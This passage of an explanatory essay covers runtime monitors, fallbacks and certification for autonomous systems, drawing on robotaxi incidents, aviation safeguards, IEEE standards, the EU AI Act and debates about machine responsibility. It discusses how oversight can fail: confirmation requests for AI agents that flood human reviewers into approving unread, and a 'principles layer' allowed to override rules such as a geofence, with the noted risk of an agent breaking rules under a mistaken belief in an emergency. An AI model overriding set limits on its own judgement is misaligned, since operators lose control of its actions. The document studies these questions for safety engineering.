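The car checked the situation before acting and carried out its fallback as designed. But it chose that fallback because of a false belief, like the rubble robot that lifts because it believes nobody is underneath. In Simplex terms, pulling over was a safe backup only from some states, and the software misidentified the car's state. When software can't tell two situations apart, it is safer to choose the response that does less harm if the guess is wrong. After a collision, that usually means staying still.

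### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

Stopping can also cause harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped and blocked streets. The cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo, as quoted by Stanford CIS, a car may also ask a person at the company to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed.

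Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. There is no sign that the cars misread the lights. The mistaken assumption was that a person would answer promptly. This is an environment assumption, even though it concerns the company's own staff.

A small excess of requests is enough to overwhelm the staff who answer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises this to 25, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then waits seven and a half minutes. An operator that set staffing levels from ordinary days would not foresee this, because on those days cars mostly become unsure independently of each other. A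 power cut makes them all unsure at once, much as a shared misunderstanding made Knight and Leveson's programs fail on the same inputs.

As a result, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a public hearing, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge also slowed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach the company.

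As a second fallback, Waymo then told the fleet to pull over and park, and returned the cars to their depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive reports. It later announced an update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, which should reduce requests for remote assistance in the next blackout but doesn't help in other kinds of emergency. The outage also hit mobile phone networks, and a car that has lost its connection can't send a request at all. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of stopped cars after an earthquake or flood. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that regulators should control how operators use remote assistance.

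Many checks on language-model agents work for a single action but can fail when many agents trigger them at once. AgentSpec, for example, can ask a user to confirm an unfamiliar payee, which works well for one user and one payment. But if a large supplier changed its bank account, every agent due to pay it would stop on the same morning, and a finance department with hundreds of requests to clear might start approving them without reading them.

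### Missing denominators and quiet successes

The figure of 7,000 crossings is unusually useful because it gives some idea of how often the system faced the situation in question. To calculate a failure rate, we'd also need to know how many crossings led to a request and how many requests went unanswered for too long. For most deployed monitors, outsiders don't even know how often the situation arose. They hear about conspicuous failures, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, but not about needless alarms that pilots cancel and forget.

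Successes can also go unnoticed. The public did not know about the Alaska save, in which the system took control of a diving jet, until Popular Science reported it. A monitor that correctly does nothing leaves even less of a trace, and from the outside it looks the same as a monitor that has missed something.

A large fleet may provide little evidence of how well an emergency system works. Garmin Autoland, which lands a light aircraft when the pilot can't, is installed in more than 2,500 aircraft but has only one recorded real-world activation, which was successful (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate from 2.5% to 100%. The other aircraft don't narrow that range, although their uneventful flights are some evidence that the system rarely takes over when it shouldn't. Confidence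 in Autoland therefore has to come mainly from its tests.

Auto GCAS could provide a better estimate, because the Air Force has fitted it to only about two-thirds of its F-16s. Analysts could compare ground collisions per flight hour in aircraft with and without the system, without having to judge what each pilot would have done. They would have to allow for differences between the two groups, since the Air Force equipped the newer F-16 models first and may use them for different missions. Because crashes are so rare, the comparison would also need many years of flying.

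## Certification standards and human responsibility

Before an aircraft or a robot has a field record, regulators have to decide whether it may operate. In certification, an independent body checks whether the system complies with the rules that apply to it. The body usually relies on standards, in which expert panels set out how to show compliance. Fisher, Collins and colleagues stress that certification is a legal judgement, not a scientific one. A certificate means that the system is considered safe enough and its remaining risk acceptable.

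### Hazards that nobody can list in advance

Engineers often prepare for certification by listing what could go wrong and adding a safeguard for each item. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues point out in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) that this approach assumes that the list is finite, that engineers can identify every item beforehand, and that the list stays the same for the life of the system.

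A lift comes close to meeting these conditions. Its cable can snap and its doors can jam, and those hazards will be the same in twenty years. A robot that helps an elderly person at home probably meets none of them. Every home is different, and the person's health changes. If the robot learns, its behaviour changes too, so even a complete list of hazards would go out of date. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report wide agreement that machine learning disrupts established safety engineering.

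Testing alone can't show that an aircraft is safe enough to certify. A catastrophic failure typically has to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and to show this with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to do this. Engineers therefore calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts, but nobody has a failure rate for situations the designers didn't think of.

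With a human pilot on board, the pilot deals with many of those situations, and the regulations take this for granted. No rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one came off. Software might register only that the aircraft had become unstable, and then choose a manoeuvre that needs two wings. Fisher and colleagues suggest finding such gaps by starting from the licence that a person needs for the same job. Engineers would ask:

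- what the licence tests, and how to test software for the same ability (a written exam is no use if the software can memorise the answers)
- what examiners assume about every candidate, such as common sense and a wish to stay alive
- which laws apply, and when breaking them is justified
- what the controls assume about their user, such as human hands and reaction times.

They also want regulators to specify how much work a system must do. An air traffic control system could prevent every conflict by grounding all aircraft, so its specification must require a minimum level of traffic. The safe success rate serves the same purpose for an agent under enforcement.

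### When following a rule is the wrong decision

The certification framework that Fisher and colleagues propose divides an autonomous system into three layers:

- The *reactions* layer handles continuous control, as an autopilot does when it holds a course. Engineers can examine it with control theory, simulation and tests.
- The *rules* layer applies explicit rules, such as the Rules of the Air. Model checking and runtime verification suit it well.
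- The *principles* layer takes over in exceptional situations for which no rule exists, or in which following the rule would be wrong. For a pilot, this is airmanship. Engineers can model check it if a BDI agent does the reasoning.

Suppose an unmanned aircraft is about to crash. It can stay inside its geofence, the boundary of its permitted area, and come down in a town, or cross the geofence and come down in empty country. It should tell air traffic control and cross. A monitor that always enforced the geofence would cause the worse crash. In the three-layer design, the geofence belongs to the rules layer, and the principles layer may override it. Engineers can then verify that the agent prioritizes the safety of people on the ground over staying inside the geofence.

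It is difficult to decide when the principles layer may take over. An agent that is allowed to break rules in an emergency can also break them when it wrongly believes there is one. Fisher and colleagues list how a system should recognise such situations among the questions that must be resolved for certification, but they don't resolve it. The law may not allow the exception either. They note that, when they wrote, German law did not let drivers exceed the speed limit even in life-threatening situations.

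The framework from Fisher and colleagues is a roadmap, which they illustrate with examples from seven fields, and no regulator has tried it out. It also needs precise rules, but most standards are written in ordinary prose, and they think current methods can't certify a large autonomous system directly against such texts.

### What standards and laws require

Standards bodies and lawmakers have begun to address autonomy, mostly by requiring records, explanations and ways for people to intervene. None of these amounts to a duty to check decisions at run time, so a system can keep perfect logs and still make illegal decisions.

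The British standard BS 8611 is almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). It lists 20 ethical hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) classes it as guidance, so it helps designers assess ethical risks but sets no pass-or-fail threshold for robots.

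IEEE 7001, a standard on transparency from the engineering association IEEE, does set thresholds. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft. It defines levels of transparency for five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For robots, the levels for users and investigators are, in short:

| Level | Users get | Accident investigators get |
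|---|---|---|
| 1 | a manual on how the robot will behave | a recording of the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | an interactive version of the manual | a log of sensor data, user commands and movements |
| 3 | answers to "why did you just do that?" | a log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | answers to "what would you do if …?" | the reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | not defined | tools to visualise the log |

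The published standard also has five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a good manual alone would be enough. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and want manufacturers to state the level for every group. They expect an ethical risk assessment to determine which levels a product needs. In their example, a maker of hospital cleaning robots decides to log the robots' decisions but not the reasons for them, because the robots have few behaviours and don't learn.

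IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design, and therefore fallbacks. IEEE (2024) describes it as a baseline of methods and tools for building effective fail-safe mechanisms, and Wallace, in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, calls it a requirements-based framework. According to the original project request, reproduced by StandICT.eu, the standard was to include procedures for certifying how well a system fails safely "on a scale from weak to strong". IEEE's summary of the published standard mentions no such scale. A fail-safe mechanism has to respond to failures during operation, but an aircraft can make an illegal decision even when none of its parts have failed.

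ASTM F3269, the run-time assurance standard based on the Simplex design, comes closest to requiring a run-time check, though the check covers the limits of safe flight, not the law in general. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) discusses a similar arrangement, in which conventional safety functions protect equipment that AI controls.

The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but the EU's AI Act is binding. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants and certain safety components. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee it effectively, override its output and stop it safely. Article 15 requires resilience to errors and faults, which may involve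 backup or fail-safe plans. A provider could meet these three articles without software that tests each decision against a rule.

Under Annex III of the EU's Machinery Regulation, a control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The system must also allow data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year. A run-time monitor is an obvious way to enforce the limit on movement, but the regulation doesn't require one.

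| Document | Duty while the system runs | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | none, as it is guidance | published 2016, revised 2023 |
| IEEE 7001 | record and explain, depending on the level | active since March 2022 |
| IEEE 7009 | fail safely | active since July 2024 |
| ASTM F3269 | monitor the complex function and switch to a backup | published 2017, revised 2021 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | log events and allow human oversight | applies from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products |
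| EU Machinery Regulation | stay within set limits and record safety decisions | applies from 20 January 2027 |

The EU postponed the AI Act's dates in July 2026. IEEE authorised an extension to its fail-safe standard in November 2024. The search terms Wallace lists for the extension include "near miss" and "learn from incident", which suggests it will deal with learning from accidents.

### The ethical black box

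Level 3 for investigators requires a log in a standard format, and in 2021 no such format existed for robots in general. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) gives a first draft of one. An ethical black box is a robot's equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It stores sensor readings, motor commands and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them, and stamps each record with the date and time.

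If the Cruise robotaxi had carried a device that recorded the reason for each decision, an investigator could have found the entry "side impact" just before the car began to pull over. That entry would have suggested a fault in the collision classifier rather than the steering or the brakes.

Data flow only one way, from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder can't change what the robot does. For the same reason, the recorder can't intervene to stop an accident, but its data are useful afterwards and may help prevent another.

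The draft leaves several gaps:

- *Most of the contents are optional.* Apart from its header, an operational record needs only the robot's clock time and a checksum. The fields for sensors, motors and decisions are all optional, so a recorder could comply and still be of no help to an investigator.
- *New records overwrite old ones.* A box with room for 36,000 records that writes ten a second holds one hour of data. If the robot keeps working for an hour after an accident, the evidence is gone.
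- *The checksum doesn't prevent tampering.* The draft specifies a non-cryptographic one, which reveals accidental damage. Somebody who altered a record on purpose could simply compute a new checksum.

Winfield and colleagues issued the draft as version 0.1 and asked for comments, so later versions could fix all of these.

### Asking a robot why

A user who asks why a robot did something needs an answer within seconds, while an investigator can spend weeks on a log. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a "why did you do that?" button for users. Winfield and colleagues hoped that the black box could supply the answers, but noticed that the robot's controller would then have to read its own box, so the box would no longer be passive. One solution would be a separate program that reads the box and answers the user's questions but can't send anything to the controller.

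The IEEE working group also debated whether transparency requires an explanation or just the log. An explanation is easier to understand, but the system that generates it interprets the events and can introduce errors or bias.

Little evidence shows which explanations help. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two small user studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned a goal. For the waste-store rover, this might be "I turned left to reach Waypoint C". In the smaller study, some behaviours were better explained by the condition that made them possible, such as "the route was clear". In the larger study, the researchers cautioned that the preferred explanations were also longer and more detailed, which might account for the result. In a third study, 16 people with a stake in nuclear robotics read scenarios and said what they would want to know.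 Their answers can guide a design but don't show whether the finished explanations work.

Preference is also a poor measure of safety. The larger study found that explanations can make up for mildly undesirable behaviour, so a robot that explains itself well may keep a user's trust when it ought to lose it. BS 8611 treats loss of trust as an ethical hazard and suggests explanations to restore it, which is good advice only if the robot deserves the trust. A better test is whether people understand the robot. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) found that observers who saw a live display of a robot's decision-making described what it was doing more accurately than those who saw only the robot.

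### Who answers for a decision

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose judging an agent to some extent as we judge a person. A person behaves safely if they take account of all the information they have and competently choose the safest option. An agent can be judged this way if it stores its reasons explicitly, because an inspector can then check whether it had information about a danger. Winfield and colleagues argue in their paper on the IEEE standard that accountability is impossible without adequate transparency.

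Others warn against treating machines as moral agents at all. In 2010, the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) convened a group that drew up five principles of robotics. Under these principles, humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The fourth principle forbids deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and requires that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". Joanna Bryson, who helped write the principles, has argued that describing robots as persons, or giving them moral responsibility, lets their builders and owners avoid responsibility themselves.

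In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2019) are unconvinced by the reasons roboticists give for building machines that reason morally, such as preventing harm and earning public trust. They argue that a robot that stops before it hits someone is safe, and that calling it moral only creates confusion about who is to blame. They propose that companies not sell such machines until someone provides a better justification.

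The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Alan Winfield, who builds robots with consequence engines, also helped write the EPSRC principles. Both sides want people to be able to inspect a robot's decisions and a named person to be responsible for them. The draft for the ethical black box requires the responsible person's name and contact details but makes the robot's reasons optional. The IEEE definition of transparency covers information from a system's designers as well as from the system itself.

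Fisher, Dennis and Webster apply the word "innocent" to a robot that does harm because of a false belief. Knowing that a false belief caused the harm helps an investigator trace it to the sensor or to the people who chose the sensor, but calling the robot "innocent" could suggest that nobody is at fault. First-person explanations carry a similar risk. The rover in Luckcuck and colleagues' example tells its operator "I am not supposed to collide with obstacles", as though it had accepted a duty. "The site's safety rules forbid collisions" would give the same reason and make it clear that people wrote the rule.

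A more serious disagreement is over whether machines should rank harms. An unmanned aircraft that loses power over a town will come down somewhere, so its software ranks harms implicitly even if nobody wrote a ranking. If the ranking is written down, a named person can at least approve it, and a court can ask that person to justify it. The objection to machines ranking harms is stronger for Fisher and colleagues' principles layer, where the agent applies general principles to a situation that nobody foresaw, so the person who answers for the decision could not have approved it beforehand.
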